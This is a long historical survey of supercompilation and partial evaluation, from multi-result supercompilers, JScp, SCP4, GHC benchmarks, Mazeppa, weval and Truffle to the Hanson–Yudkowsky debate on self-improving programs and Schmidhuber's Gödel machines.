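The higher supercompiler used a crude search, trying all expressions smaller than the one that had set off the whistle, in order of size, and supercompiling candidates to test them. This is feasible for an expression with a handful of symbols, but the number of candidates grows very quickly with size. In *Towards Effective Two-Level Supercompilation*, Klyuchnikov (2010) presented a faster technique that looks for lemmas by analysing the expressions already in the unfinished tree.

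Supercompilation ends because it generalizes, so a supercompiler that keeps finding lemmas instead could run forever. Klyuchnikov and Romanenko left this problem open, but proposed letting each earlier expression prompt a lemma only once. The next time that expression sets off the whistle, the supercompiler must generalize. Hamilton wrote that lemma-based supercompilation could achieve speedups similar to those of his hierarchy but had no automatic procedure, because the search has infinitely many branches. This seems a little harsh, since Klyuchnikov and Romanenko's program found the lemmas in their examples without help, but unlike Hamilton's transformers, it had no proof of termination.

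The general algorithm allows any number of levels, but Klyuchnikov and Romanenko implemented only two. Their check for improvement relied on marks from an ordinary supercompiler, and a supercompiler that itself uses lemmas would need a different check. The examples therefore show the benefit of adding a second level, but not whether a third level would help.

### Many residual programs instead of one

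A supercompiler makes many choices, above all about when to generalize and how far. Klyuchnikov and Romanenko proposed multi-result supercompilation, which follows several alternatives and returns a set of residual programs. This makes the lower supercompiler better at proving lemmas. Two equivalent expressions may yield different programs if the supercompiler produces only one for each, but if it produces a set for each, any program common to both sets proves them equivalent.

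They presented this as a case of Turchin's law of branching growth of the penultimate level, by which the systems just below a new controller multiply. A higher supercompiler looking for a match can use a hundred versions of a program, while a programmer who wants one fast program has little use for them. The example fits the law well, but the law doesn't help with the computation needed to produce the versions, which turned out to be the main difficulty.

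Krustev's *Optimizing Program Size Using Multi-result Supercompilation* (2020) explains why the additional choices can be worthwhile even with a single level. The place where the whistle goes off isn't always the best place to generalize, so a multi-result supercompiler can consider generalizing at every step and abandon a version when the whistle goes off.

The number of versions can grow exponentially. Listing all the results for the string-search test took too long, even though Krustev generalized only where driving might copy code. The solution was to store the versions in one compact structure that shares their common parts, and to extract only the smallest graph. The extraction takes polynomial time in the size of the structure.

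For the string search, the graphs ranged from 38 to 1,055 nodes. An ordinary supercompiler would usually produce the last version in the structure, which had 39, so the search saved one node. In an example designed to make programs grow, the search reduced the graph from 37 nodes to 15, but the 15-node version left the new program some computation that the supercompiler could have done in advance. A better version, with 17 nodes, left none of that computation to the new program and copied no code. Krustev found it by changing how the search measured size.

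Other researchers also reduced the search. Grechanik, Klyuchnikov and Romanenko (2013), in *Staged multi-result supercompilation*, filtered the results before producing them. Klimov, Klyuchnikov and Romanenko (2012), in *Automatic verification of counter systems via domain-specific multi-result supercompilation*, worked on models that consist of a few changing counts, much like the cache protocols described earlier. They found that using the special features of these models reduced the search drastically. Mazeppa, a modern supercompiler for functional languages that compute arguments before calls, lets users control by hand which functions it unfolds.

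In *Supercompilation by hypergraph transformation* (2013), Grechanik connected these ideas to equality saturation, a compiler technique that stores many equivalent versions of a program together and selects one only at the end. Grechanik represented the program as a hypergraph, in which one link can join several nodes, and showed that higher-level supercompilation arises naturally in this setting.

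## 1998–2026: Attempts to put the methods to practical use

Most of these transformers accepted only small languages that researchers had designed for the purpose, but Turchin wanted to reach working programmers. In the late 1990s he and Yuri Mostovoy, who had worked on Wall Street, founded Supercompilers LLC to build a supercompiler for Java. Half the team was around New York and half was in Moscow. In *Profile of Valentin Turchin*, Goertzel (2000) announced that the supercompiler would go on sale in 2001 and make Java programs run 100 times faster. He expected the internet to become "100 times smarter" on the same hardware.

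A program can become 100 times faster only if 99 per cent of its work is unnecessary. Turchin had come fairly close to this with interpreters, where a 40-fold speedup meant that 97.5 per cent of the work was overhead. There was no reason to expect so much waste in ordinary Java programs. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was also close to the company, wrote its white paper with Andrei and Arkady Klimov in April 2002.

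PyPy's page *Supercompilation* reproduces part of that white paper. The excerpt calls partial evaluation "important yet severely limited in scope", because binding-time analysis cannot use the values that variables take while a program runs. The company argued that partial evaluation could specialize only a very small percentage of the code in complex real programs. Partial evaluation nevertheless reached industry first, in systems that do not use binding-time analysis.

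### The Java supercompiler

Goertzel and Andrei Klimov gave the same reason for choosing Java. Older languages such as C++ were too closely tied to hardware details, whereas Java had fairly strict and transparent rules. But Java's objects broke an assumption that supercompilers for functional languages had relied on.

In a functional language, a supercompiler can write code to rebuild a known value wherever the new program needs it. This can go wrong in Java. Suppose a program creates a bank account with a balance of 10 and two parts of the program refer to it. When one part withdraws 5, the balance must become 5 for both. If the supercompiler wrote code to build the account separately for each part, the second account would still hold 10.

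In *Особенности построения суперкомпилятора языка Java* (2008), an overview of how his team built the Java supercompiler JScp, Klimov described a two-stage solution. JScp first copies almost every operation on objects into the new program, even those it has already carried out itself. Once the program is complete, it finds and deletes operations that cannot affect the result.

JScp also dropped Turchin's way of deciding when to stop, a whistle that compares states along a single branch of the computation. This was awkward for a language with several kinds of loop and special blocks for handling errors. JScp instead processes the body of each construct separately and compares the states at its exits. This resembles what ordinary compilers do, but it does not guarantee that supercompilation ends, so the user has to decide how far JScp follows method calls.

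The user also has to decide how JScp handles the code after a conditional statement. JScp can generate that code once, discarding the information about which outcome occurred, or generate a specialized copy for each outcome. With 20 conditionals in a row, always copying would produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions of the code after the last one. Klimov (2012), in *Towards application of supercompilation and metacomputation to high performance computing*, presented this as a choice for a human.

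His main example there is an interpreter for arithmetic expressions. The Java program represents the assignment x = 0.5 · (x + a/x) as a tree of objects and executes it repeatedly, which brings *x* closer and closer to the square root of *a*. In plain notation, with array entries numbered from 0, JScp turned it into this:

```
values := [a, 1]
repeat iters times:
     x := values[1]
     values[1] := 0.5 · (x + a / x)
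the result is values[1]
```

The new program no longer contains the tree or the interpreter. It still fills the first entry of the array `values`, where the interpreter kept its variables, but never reads that entry.

In 2008 Klimov reported that JScp made interpreters of expressions over numbers, vectors and matrices about ten times faster, depending on the expression. This was a tenth of the factor Goertzel had announced, even though interpreters are the kind of program that suits supercompilation best. Todd Veldhuizen, who devised the example, had already shown that a partial evaluator for parts of C++ and Java could make the same improvement. JScp's advantage was that it did this with general methods for nearly all of Java.

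The team developed the first version of JScp at the company between 1999 and 2003 and gradually improved it afterwards. By 2008, seven years after the planned launch, the work depended on Russian research grants, and Klimov described its first goal as a minimal supercompiler that would make practical sense. JScp produced good results only when the user set many options by hand. The developers were surprised that people could read the resulting programs quite easily, although they could not easily tell how a particular line had been produced.

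### SCP4 and the checking of protocols

The Refal supercompiler SCP4 was used to check safety properties, a task in which the speed of the new program does not matter. According to the Liverpool page *Supercompilation*, SCP4 folds the computation into a finite graph, as other supercompilers do, then analyses properties of the whole graph and specializes it again. If a test of a safety property can never fail, this process may remove every branch that returns `False`.

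Its main test was the series of cache coherence protocols described earlier. In *Case study*, Lisitsa (2005) considered verifying such protocols for every possible number of processors to be non-trivial, though sometimes feasible. Testing a protocol with two, three or four processors could reveal an error but could not rule out errors with larger numbers.

SCP4 succeeded with the whole series. It checked IEEE Futurebus+ in about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for an earlier method, though these rough timings were taken years apart on different computers. *Verifying Programs via Intermediate Interpretation* (2017) also mentions supercompilation of Petri nets, which model systems as tokens moving between places, and of cryptographic protocols. Researchers used a supercompiler interactively to search for attacks on insecure protocols.

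Verification avoids several of the difficulties JScp had. Nobody has to run the residual program, so it can be long, ugly or slow, and users can wait a few seconds or even minutes for a proof. The goal is also exact, since `False` either disappears or remains. But if it remains, the user does not know whether the protocol is unsafe or the supercompiler generalized too much. The models also omit low-level details of how a real machine carries out a protocol, so a protocol proved safe could still fail because of an error in those details.

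### Haskell: faster programs, much slower compiling

Haskell, a lazy functional language, seemed better suited to optimization. Its ordinary values never change, so the problem with objects mostly does not arise, and its programmers often build a list in one function only to take it apart in the next. Neil Mitchell wrote a supercompiler for Haskell as part of his doctoral thesis of 2007–2008. Max Bolingbroke, supervised by Simon Peyton Jones, then built one into the Glasgow Haskell Compiler (GHC), the language's standard compiler, and tested it more thoroughly than anyone had tested a supercompiler before.

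*Call-by-need supercompilation* (Bolingbroke, 2013) tested supercompilation on 30 small programs. Twelve came from Nofib, a general collection of Haskell benchmarks not written with supercompilation in mind. Most of the others contained obvious opportunities for it. The table compares the results with GHC's normal optimized output.

| Program | Running time | Memory allocated | Code size | Compile time |
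|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 (geometric mean) | −42% | −34% | +37% | 20 times as long |
| `SumTree`, with an obvious opportunity | −89% | −100% | +28% | 12 times |
| `KMP`, a search for the pattern AAB | −34% | 0% | +78% | 1.6 times |
| `integrate`, from Nofib | −62% | −61% | +98% | 481 times |
| `queens`, from Nofib | 0% | +41% | +89% | 357 times |
| `tak`, from Nofib | 0% | +8,227% | +48% | 292 times |
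| `x2n1`, from Nofib | 0% | −75% | −7% | 1,321 times |

The average of 42 per cent comes largely from the programs with obvious opportunities for supercompilation. Six of the twelve Nofib programs did not become any faster, one became 8 per cent slower, and only `integrate` gained more than 15 per cent. Compiling them took between 61 and 1,321 times as long. Bolingbroke did not try the rest of Nofib because its larger programs generally took an extremely long time to supercompile.

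GHC removes many intermediate lists with a specialized method that takes little computation. When Bolingbroke turned this method off in the comparison version, the supercompiler's advantage in running time rose from 42 to 74 per cent. GHC therefore already gave Haskell programmers much of what supercompilation could offer.

Some runs of Bolingbroke's supercompiler had not finished after several hours. He had a proof that it terminates, but the proof gives no useful limit on the time. He found huge numbers of states that differed only in small details. He got a result for `tak` by preventing the supercompiler from using information from successful tests. For two programs that search for prime numbers, he limited the number of steps to ten times the size of the source program.

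The supercompiler also interfered with GHC's other optimizations. `tak` is a short loop over three integers. GHC normally detects that the loop will need all three and stores them in an efficient form. The supercompiler split the loop into several functions that call one another, and GHC no longer detected this. The supercompiled program allocated 83 times as much memory as the original.

Another benchmark, which Bolingbroke took from Mitchell's collection, multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products. The supercompiler made it 12 per cent faster but doubled its memory use, because it stopped too early when one of its two whistles wrongly flagged the second round of a short loop as the start of an endless one. When Bolingbroke raised the number of alarms allowed for that whistle from one to 100, the running time fell by a further 94 per cent.

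Giving the supercompiler more information did not always produce better programs. In a benchmark that pairs up the elements of two trees, ignoring the results of successful tests cut the running time by a further 82 per cent, because the supercompiler happened to choose a better generalization. Disabling a feature that undoes work after an alarm had a similar effect, and Bolingbroke could not explain why. A programmer who gets a slow program has little chance of guessing which setting to change.

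### Mazeppa and a formula with eight clauses

Mazeppa's developers regard this unpredictability as the main reason supercompilation did not spread. Their example pairs a formula of seven variables and eight clauses with a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes the formula true. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "*a*, or not *b*, or not *c*", and at least one alternative must be true in every clause.

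The program first turns the formula into a tree of tests. A smaller formula, "(*a* or *b*) and (*c* or *d*)", is enough to show what goes wrong:

```
if a:              if c: true;  otherwise if d: true;  otherwise: false
otherwise, if b:   if c: true;  otherwise if d: true;  otherwise: false
otherwise:         false
```

The first clause can succeed in two ways, so the tree contains two copies of the second clause. With three alternatives per clause, each clause appears three times as often as the one before it. If nothing is shared, eight clauses give 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 2,187 = 3,280 copies, so a formula with 24 alternatives becomes a tree with 9,840 tests. A ninth clause would add 6,561 more copies.

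When run normally, the program builds only the parts of this tree that it needs for one set of values. The supercompiler has no values, so it follows every branch and writes out the whole tree. It also tries to solve the formula in advance, which can take exponential time too.

Mazeppa lets the user write `@extract` before a function. The supercompiler then replaces each call to that function with a variable and transforms the call and its surroundings separately. Marking the function that holds the formula prevents Mazeppa from solving the formula in advance, and marking the function for "and" as well prevents the copying. The output then contains essentially the original solver. This is the sensible result here, but the user had to recognize that supercompilation would not help and switch it off in the right two places.

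Mazeppa's developers hope that compilers for other languages will place such marks automatically, for example where a function uses one of its inputs more than once. They advise against supercompiling a whole user program or giving Mazeppa heavy calculations, because checking for endless growth makes these extremely slow. They also left out functions that take other functions as inputs. Such functions complicate the handling of variable names, which in one of Bolingbroke and Peyton Jones's examples had taken up 42 per cent of their supercompiler's time.

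The Mazeppa developers' open questions still include heuristics that would make supercompilation predictable and specializing Mazeppa to a fixed interpreter, which would be a version of the second Futamura projection.

### Compiling JavaScript by the first projection

The first projection has had more success on its own. Fast engines for languages such as JavaScript usually contain an interpreter and one or more just-in-time compilers, which translate parts of a program while it runs. Building them by hand can take dozens of years of engineering work, and every compiler must agree with the interpreter about what each instruction means. Fallin and Bernstein noted in *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation* (2025) that disagreements regularly cause security holes in the three major JavaScript engines. Deriving the compiled code from the interpreter, as the first projection does, leaves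 only one definition to maintain.

Their tool, weval, specializes interpreters that a conventional compiler has translated into WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for browsers and servers. It builds on constant propagation, a standard optimization that finds which variables have a single known value at each point of a program. Constant propagation alone leaves the interpreter of the language with `double`, `down` and `back j` unchanged. The instruction counter *k* is 1 on the first pass through the interpreter's loop, 2 on the second and 3 on the third, but constant propagation has only one entry for the start of the loop, so it marks *k* as unknown.

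Futamura's 1971 algorithm dealt with this by recording each value of *k* together with the place in the interpreter. In weval, the interpreter's author adds an instruction, `update_context(k)`, at the end of the loop. Weval then analyses a separate copy of the loop for each value of *k*, and ordinary optimization completes the specialization.

Fallin and Bernstein considered doing without this annotation. A specializer could follow every loop it meets, but it might never stop, and rules for guessing which loops to follow fail rather easily. Another option is to make people write their interpreters in a supplied framework, but then nobody can use the tool on an existing interpreter. A few annotations seemed a small burden in comparison.

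A second group of annotations concerns memory. An interpreter keeps the variables of the source program in an array, and a specializer cannot assume that no other part of the system looks at that array. With suitable annotations, weval can keep the variables in local storage and write them back only where the author says it must. Fallin and Bernstein measured the effect on an interpreter with ten instructions, running a program that adds up the numbers from 0 to 100 million:

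| Way of running the program | Time compared with compiled C |
|---|---|
| Equivalent program written in C | 1.00 |
| Interpreter, compiled for the processor | 8.01 |
| Interpreter, in WebAssembly | 12.69 |
| Same interpreter after weval | 4.53 |
| After weval, with variables in local storage | 1.01 |

Almost nothing of the interpreter is left in the last row. The gains on real languages were smaller. SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, became 2.17 times as fast on a standard set of benchmarks, and 2.93 times as fast on the benchmark that improved most. An interpreter for Lua, a small scripting language, became 1.84 times as fast on a few simple tests. Removing the interpreter's loop doesn't remove work such as checking whether a JavaScript addition involves numbers or text.

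SpiderMonkey generates short pieces of code while a program runs, to handle the types of data it encounters. These do not yet exist when weval runs, so it cannot specialize them. Fallin and Bernstein therefore ran the engine's test suite, collected the 2,320 pieces it produced, and included them from the start. These covered every case in the benchmarks.

SpiderMonkey needed about a thousand lines of changes and Lua about 230, including those for porting it to WebAssembly. JavaScript programs behaved as before, and SpiderMonkey still passed all its tests. Compiling 337,000 lines of JavaScript took 350 seconds of processor time and increased the WebAssembly code from 8 to 52 mebibytes. That is slow for a compiler, but the slowdown is much smaller than the factors of several hundred in the Haskell experiments.

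Code compiled by weval is still much slower than code from the best hand-built compilers. On an ordinary processor, SpiderMonkey's optimizing compiler produces code 3.86 times as fast as its simplest compiler, which does roughly what weval does. The optimizing compiler records which types occur while the program runs and generates code only for those, whereas weval finishes compiling before the program starts.

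### Truffle and PyPy

Truffle, the language framework in Oracle's GraalVM, specializes a program while it runs, using what it has observed so far. Language developers write the interpreter in Java as a tree in which each node executes one operation of the source program. If an addition has received only whole numbers, the partial evaluator compiles only that case, on the assumption that this will continue. If text later appears, execution returns to the interpreter, the node adapts, and Truffle compiles the new version. In 2017 Truffle's developers measured their JavaScript implementation at 0.83 times the speed of V8, the engine in Google's Chrome, on which Google had spent many years.

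To get this speed, developers must write the interpreter specially for Truffle and mark where the partial evaluator should stop following calls. Programs also run slowly until the system has observed and compiled enough of their code. SpiderMonkey could not use Truffle's approach on WebAssembly, which does not let a program generate new code as it runs.

PyPy, a fast version of Python, starts from an interpreter too, but does not use partial evaluation. Izawa, Masuhara and Bolz-Tereick (2025), in *A Lightweight Method for Generating Multi-Tier JIT Compilation Virtual Machine*, describe its method, meta-tracing. The system counts how often the source program repeats each loop. Once a loop has become frequent, the system records everything the interpreter does during one pass, removes the interpreter's bookkeeping and compiles what remains. For the three-instruction program `double`, `down`,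 `back 1`, the recording would come to this:

```
a := 2·a
n := n − 1
check that n > 0; if not, return to the interpreter
repeat
```

The code a tracer produces is close to what a specializer would produce. The methods differ more when a loop contains a branch. A partial evaluator such as weval compiles both paths before the program runs, while a tracer records only the path the program took and inserts a check in case it later takes the other. If programs often leave the recorded path, tracing loses much of its advantage. Tracing also requires annotations that show where the source program's loops close, which values stay constant and which functions have no side effects.

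Izawa and his co-authors used such annotations to build a second compiler from the same framework. They wrote one version of an interpreter so that the tracer recorded only calls to ready-made routines, which it can do quickly, and kept the usual version for frequent loops. On a realistic workload, the combination ran about 15 per cent faster during the starting phase, but its top speed fell by up to 5 per cent. As in Turchin's 1993 experiment, the new ability came from what people had written into the interpreter, while the underlying tool stayed almost the same.

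### No need for self-application

None of these systems produces its compiler by applying a specializer to itself. Fallin and Bernstein mentioned the second and third projections only to explain that they are more difficult. The second projection would only speed up compiling, and weval compiles each program once, before anybody uses it. Weval also already avoids most of the repeated work by storing earlier results. They thought the second projection might become useful if weval ran alongside the program, but it would probably require more annotations, and they did not know whether it was feasible.

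Klimov noticed that three specializers in commercial use, those in GraalVM, the Julia compiler and the AnyDSL framework, do not use binding-time analysis, relying instead on annotations or a particular style of programming. This surprised him, because the analysis shows users in advance what a specializer will do. He suggested as reasons that it required an unfamiliar way of thinking and lacked good tools. There may be a simpler explanation. Jones's group introduced the analysis because Mix could not usefully specialize itself without it, and a specializer that is never applied to itself can make its decisions while processing the actual source program.

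### Klimov's diagnosis

Klimov gave his explanation for the slow progress in January 2022, in a talk he was also preparing for PEPM, the regular workshop on partial evaluation and program manipulation. He thought the founders had underestimated the difficulty. They had hoped for a great optimizer that worked at the press of a button, but he saw three obstacles to building one.

One obstacle was compilation time. People expect a compiler to take about twice as long for a program twice the size, but the time supercompilation takes can grow exponentially. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (November 2026) shows that this expectation has not changed. According to the paper, ordinary compilers still combine fast analysis with fast rewriting, giving up precision to save time, and researchers have barely explored some of the slower combinations.

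Long running times alone would not make supercompilation impractical. Klimov pointed to satisfiability solvers, which can also take exponential time but have become unexpectedly successful, and he wanted supercompilers to use the full power of modern computers in the same way. The second obstacle he identified was that optimization has no equivalent of a satisfiability solver's test for whether it has found a solution, because there is no general notion of the "most optimized program" for an algorithm to approach. Bolingbroke's benchmarks illustrate this, since a change that made one program faster often made another larger or slower.

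The third obstacle, which Klimov considered the most important, is that nobody knows how to specify to the machine what the user wants from a transformation. One user may want a fast program, another a small one, and a third may want a form in which some property is easy to see. Verification with SCP4 avoided this problem because its users could state their goal in a single word, `False`. For other purposes, Klimov proposed that the computer guarantee that every version is equivalent to the original, while a person chooses among the versions inside the editing tools that programmers already use. His example was JaSpe, a Java specializer by Igor Adamovich that extends the Eclipse editor.

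Turchin wanted the machine to repeat metasystem transitions on its own. Klimov retreated considerably from that plan by putting a person back in control of every important step. In 2008, he had described the person's role in Turchin's own terms, as the controlling part of a metasystem.

Klimov also doubted that compilers would ever be the decisive application, because they were not expensive enough to produce. That seems right for simple compilers, which a good programmer can write in a few weeks, but less convincing for a fast JavaScript engine, which is where Truffle and weval found their uses. Klimov himself named GraalVM as an exception and expected more demand from small languages made for particular fields.

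He still claimed that the large-scale metasystem transition Turchin had predicted was "already happening" and had accelerated over the previous decade. His own survey gives this only partial support. It describes program verification and proof assistants as developing rapidly, but says verification so far involves no genuine metacomputation. It lists three commercial cases of partial evaluation, but only research and prototypes for supercompilation. Programs that examine other programs had certainly multiplied by 2022, but not programs that transform them as deeply as Turchin intended.

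The research community has also remained small. The Program Systems Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences held workshops on metacomputation at Pereslavl-Zalessky in 2008, 2010 and 2012, the last named after Turchin. Neil Jones was a guest at the second and third. Among the newer tools, Mazeppa is available through OCaml's package manager, and its output can be translated into C. Its developers present it as a more practical alternative to earlier supercompilers, meant to be built into other people's compilers. weval has gone further into everyday use. It is part of StarlingMonkey, a version of SpiderMonkey for WebAssembly servers, where it compiles JavaScript programs before they start.

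## 2003–2013: Arguments over whether a program can keep improving itself

The practical tools did without self-application, but it interested AI theorists because a program that can improve programs might improve itself, and the improved version might do so again. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI could become vastly more capable in this way within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky thought this likely, and Hanson doubted it. The book collects their blog posts, most of them from late 2008. One of Yudkowsky's examples was the optimizing compiler, which can improve itself once but no further.

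### A compiler applied to itself

An optimizing compiler makes a program faster without changing what it computes. Let T be a compiler whose input and output are in the same language, and suppose that someone has written T in that language too. It meets this condition:

T(p)(x) = p(x) for every program p and input x.

Yudkowsky gave the argument in words. To make it exact, call the compiler's optimized copy T₁ and put T in the place of p:

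```
T₁     =  T(T)
T₁(p)  =  T(T)(p)
       =  T(p)        (T preserves meaning)
```

So T₁ returns the same text as T for every program. Suppose that T doubles the speed of the programs it processes and takes 100 seconds to process its own text. T₁ then processes T's text in 50 seconds and returns T₁, letter for letter. Either compiler turns a program that takes ten minutes into the same five-minute version, but T₁ does so sooner. The compiler generator that reproduces its own text is an example of this.

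One can also run T₁ on its own text instead of T's. Since T₁ does whatever T does, the result is T(T₁), which is a new program only if T can further improve its own output. Turchin thought that supercompilers generally could not do this, though Lisitsa and Nemytykh found exceptions. Suppose the second pass makes a small improvement and produces T₂, which needs 45 seconds. T₂ still returns exactly what T would have returned, and anyone who wants a second pass over their own program can get it by running T twice. For any given text, the gains must also end, because every version has to write out the same result, which takes some minimum number of steps.

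Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggested that a supercompiler might gain 20 per cent the first time it was applied to its own code and 3 per cent the second, with no further gain after a few more applications. These figures are illustrative and were never measured. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, credited the example to a 2012 article by Francis Heylighen, who had worked with Turchin on Principia Cybernetica. Measurements of the partial evaluator Mix showed a gain of about twofold.

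The derivation assumes that T's output does not depend on how fast T runs. Yudkowsky noticed an exception. A compiler might search through so many possible optimizations that it has to stop when its time runs out. A faster copy then gets further in the same time and produces better code. Yudkowsky supposed that a compiler running at its original speed finds a 20 per cent improvement, and that twice as much searching would find twice as much. Starting from a speed of 1, the compiler improves as follows:

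```
round 1:   1 + 0.2 · 1      =  1.2
round 2:   1 + 0.2 · 1.2    =  1.24
round 3:   1 + 0.2 · 1.24   =  1.248
limit:     1 / (1 − 0.2)    =  1.25
```

If the first search found a 50 per cent improvement, the limit on speed would be 2. At 100 per cent, the speed would rise without limit to 2, 3, 4 and so on. But that would require opportunities for improvement never to run out, and Yudkowsky called even his own assumption unrealistic. A compiler usually finds the easy improvements first. Once a copy is fast enough to finish the whole search, extra speed no longer changes its output, and the original argument applies again.

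A successor that produces better programs than T must return different text for at least some inputs. T can't produce such a successor by optimizing itself, because it preserves the function of any program it optimizes, including its own. T's text determines an output for every program but contains no measure of how good that output is, so somebody has to add one, such as the average running time of the compiled programs on a set of benchmarks. Under that measure, a successor may return different programs than T does, as long as each is equivalent to the program it received. Hamilton, rather than a program, made a change of this kind in moving from supercompilation to distillation.

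### EURISKO

Yudkowsky's other example, EURISKO, did change what it computed. Douglas Lenat wrote the program in the early 1980s, and it searched for good designs using heuristics, or rules of thumb. It could also use heuristics to modify heuristics, including the ones that did the modifying. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and went on to "investigate cases close to extremes". EURISKO designed electronic circuits and fleets for the war game Traveller, and it became champion of the game without having played a human before. Then it "ran out of steam", in Yudkowsky's words, even though Lenat had been helping it prune its heuristics.

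Yudkowsky attributed this to EURISKO's lack of insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson preferred Lenat's own conclusion, that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. That conclusion had led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc's statements were only words in a data structure, not knowledge.

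EURISKO can hardly settle the question, because it was a single program that worked with its author's help. The forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* also complains that Lenat's introductory paper doesn't make clear even what the main loop looks like. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many researchers had concluded from EURISKO and similar failures that a machine can't improve itself without limit, and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall thought they had generalized too much from systems of low ability. His main counterexample was the scientific community, which seems able to go on learning although each of its members reaches a limit. But scientists also make new observations, so their progress doesn't show what a program could achieve by working only on its own text.

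### Flatline or explosion

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to compound interest. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 in three years if its owner spends the interest, but reinvested interest makes the total grow exponentially. In the same way, if progress y depends on time as y = f(t), feeding the results back replaces this with

dy/dt = f(y),

so that the rate of progress depends on how much there has already been. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to die out almost at once or to explode, because steady growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. The compiler and EURISKO died out because they were far worse at improving programs than the people who had written them. An AI that was good enough at redesigning its own algorithms would, he thought, be on the other side of the threshold.

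Hanson saw no reason to treat changes to a mind's own design as special. Many innovations had widened the range of things people could change, yet the growth rate of the world economy had very rarely jumped. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make better tools, and using those tools to make even better ones. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without becoming radically more productive. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. In a later post he compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right.

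Yudkowsky answered with the example of the compiler. If computers speed up typing but not thinking, a team may become 20 per cent more productive but only 2 per cent better at the work that leads to the next improvement. This explains Engelbart's case quite well, but it also supports part of Hanson's argument, since it implies that a system must improve at nearly everything its progress depends on. The equation could not be used to decide between them because nobody knew f for an AI, and Yudkowsky did not think solving it would describe a self-improving AI. For a compiler that finds nothing to improve in its own output, f is known and drops to zero after one step.

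### Limits on every optimizer

Three older theorems apply to any program that improves programs, whatever its method. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given nontrivial property. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. Being equivalent to a particular program is such a property, and we can show that it is undecidable using Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide whether any given program stops. For any program P, we can construct a program Q that ignores its input, runs P on 0 and then outputs 1. Q is equivalent to the program "output 1" if and only if P stops on 0, so a general test for equivalence would also decide whether any given program stops.

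Despite this, a compiler can be correct by using only steps that always preserve meaning, as driving does. But every correct compiler must fail to recognize some equivalent programs.

No compiler can always find the smallest equivalent program either. If P never stops on 0, Q never outputs anything, and its smallest equivalent is a bare endless loop such as `L: go to L`. If P does stop, the smallest equivalent has to output 1. The output of such a compiler would therefore show whether P stops. So every correct compiler can be improved, because there is always some program that it fails to make as small as possible, and one can add that program and its smallest version to the compiler as a special case. But the theorem gives no general way of finding such cases, and each one adds very little.

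Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program. For any chosen speedup, such as from *t* steps to the logarithm of *t*, his theorem guarantees a function such that, for every program that computes it, another program is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. If one program takes 1,000,000 steps on some large input, another takes about 20, a third is faster than the second on larger inputs, and so on forever.

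The proof constructs the function by numbering all programs and making the function's output differ from that of each program that runs too quickly. The threshold for "too quickly" is a longer time for programs early in the list than for later ones. To compute the function, a program has to work out which programs in the list were too quick, and the early ones take longest to check. But the function needs to differ from each one on only one input, so a table can store the results for the first ten programs, or the first thousand, and save the time for checking them. A longer table always gives a faster program for large inputs. The proof guarantees that the right table exists but gives no way to compute it.

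These results still allow large gains on the programs people care about. Blum's function has no use outside the proof, and a compiler that misses some equivalences may still find the ones that matter. Turchin's and Hamilton's speedups are compatible with all three theorems. The constant-factor limit on positive supercompilation is much stricter, but it does not apply to every method.

### A machine that must prove its rewrites useful

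In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, proposed a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed formulas that refer to their own provability.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which acts on the outside world, and a proof searcher. The machine's goal is to maximize a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect for the rest of its life. Its axioms describe what each hardware instruction does and the resources it uses, whatever the designers know about the environment, the rules of probability, the utility function and the machine's own initial software. Schmidhuber pointed out that a program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own text.

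The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which can write a candidate rewrite and build a proof about it.
2. Every line of a proof must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of inference, or record something the machine has observed in its own memory. This keeps false theorems out as long as the axioms are true.
3. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a statement of this form: the expected utility of rewriting now is greater than the expected utility of continuing to search.
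4. The machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof of the statement in step 3 shows that accepting this rewrite is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber called such rewrites globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the current proof searcher.

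The new software need not compute the same function as the old, so the compiler argument does not apply. The utility function also provides a standard of "better", which T lacks. Schmidhuber's examples range from making a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast to spending ten years of a hundred-year life building better hardware. Turchin's towers need a separate program for each level of control, whereas here one program examines all of its own parts. Schmidhuber wrote that this collapses all the levels into one, because a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for every later rewrite it affects.

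### Objections and replies

The most obvious difficulty is how long the search takes. The initial proof searcher divides its time among the small programs according to their length. If the language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one step in every 10²⁰, so a machine running a billion steps per second would need about 3,000 years to give it a single step. Schmidhuber replied that earlier designs by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter would always suffer from such factors because their search procedures could not change, whereas a Gödel machine can replace its own. But it has to find the first replacement at the original speed. He left open which theorems the designers should add at the start to make this practical.

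He also answered a list of common questions. One objection was that AI systems of the time could not prove difficult theorems without human help, and he replied that important proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, already depended on computers. He also argued that the machine could not give itself a utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing, because it would first have to prove that the change was good by its present utility function. That reply seems right, but the same requirement would protect a badly chosen utility function just as firmly.

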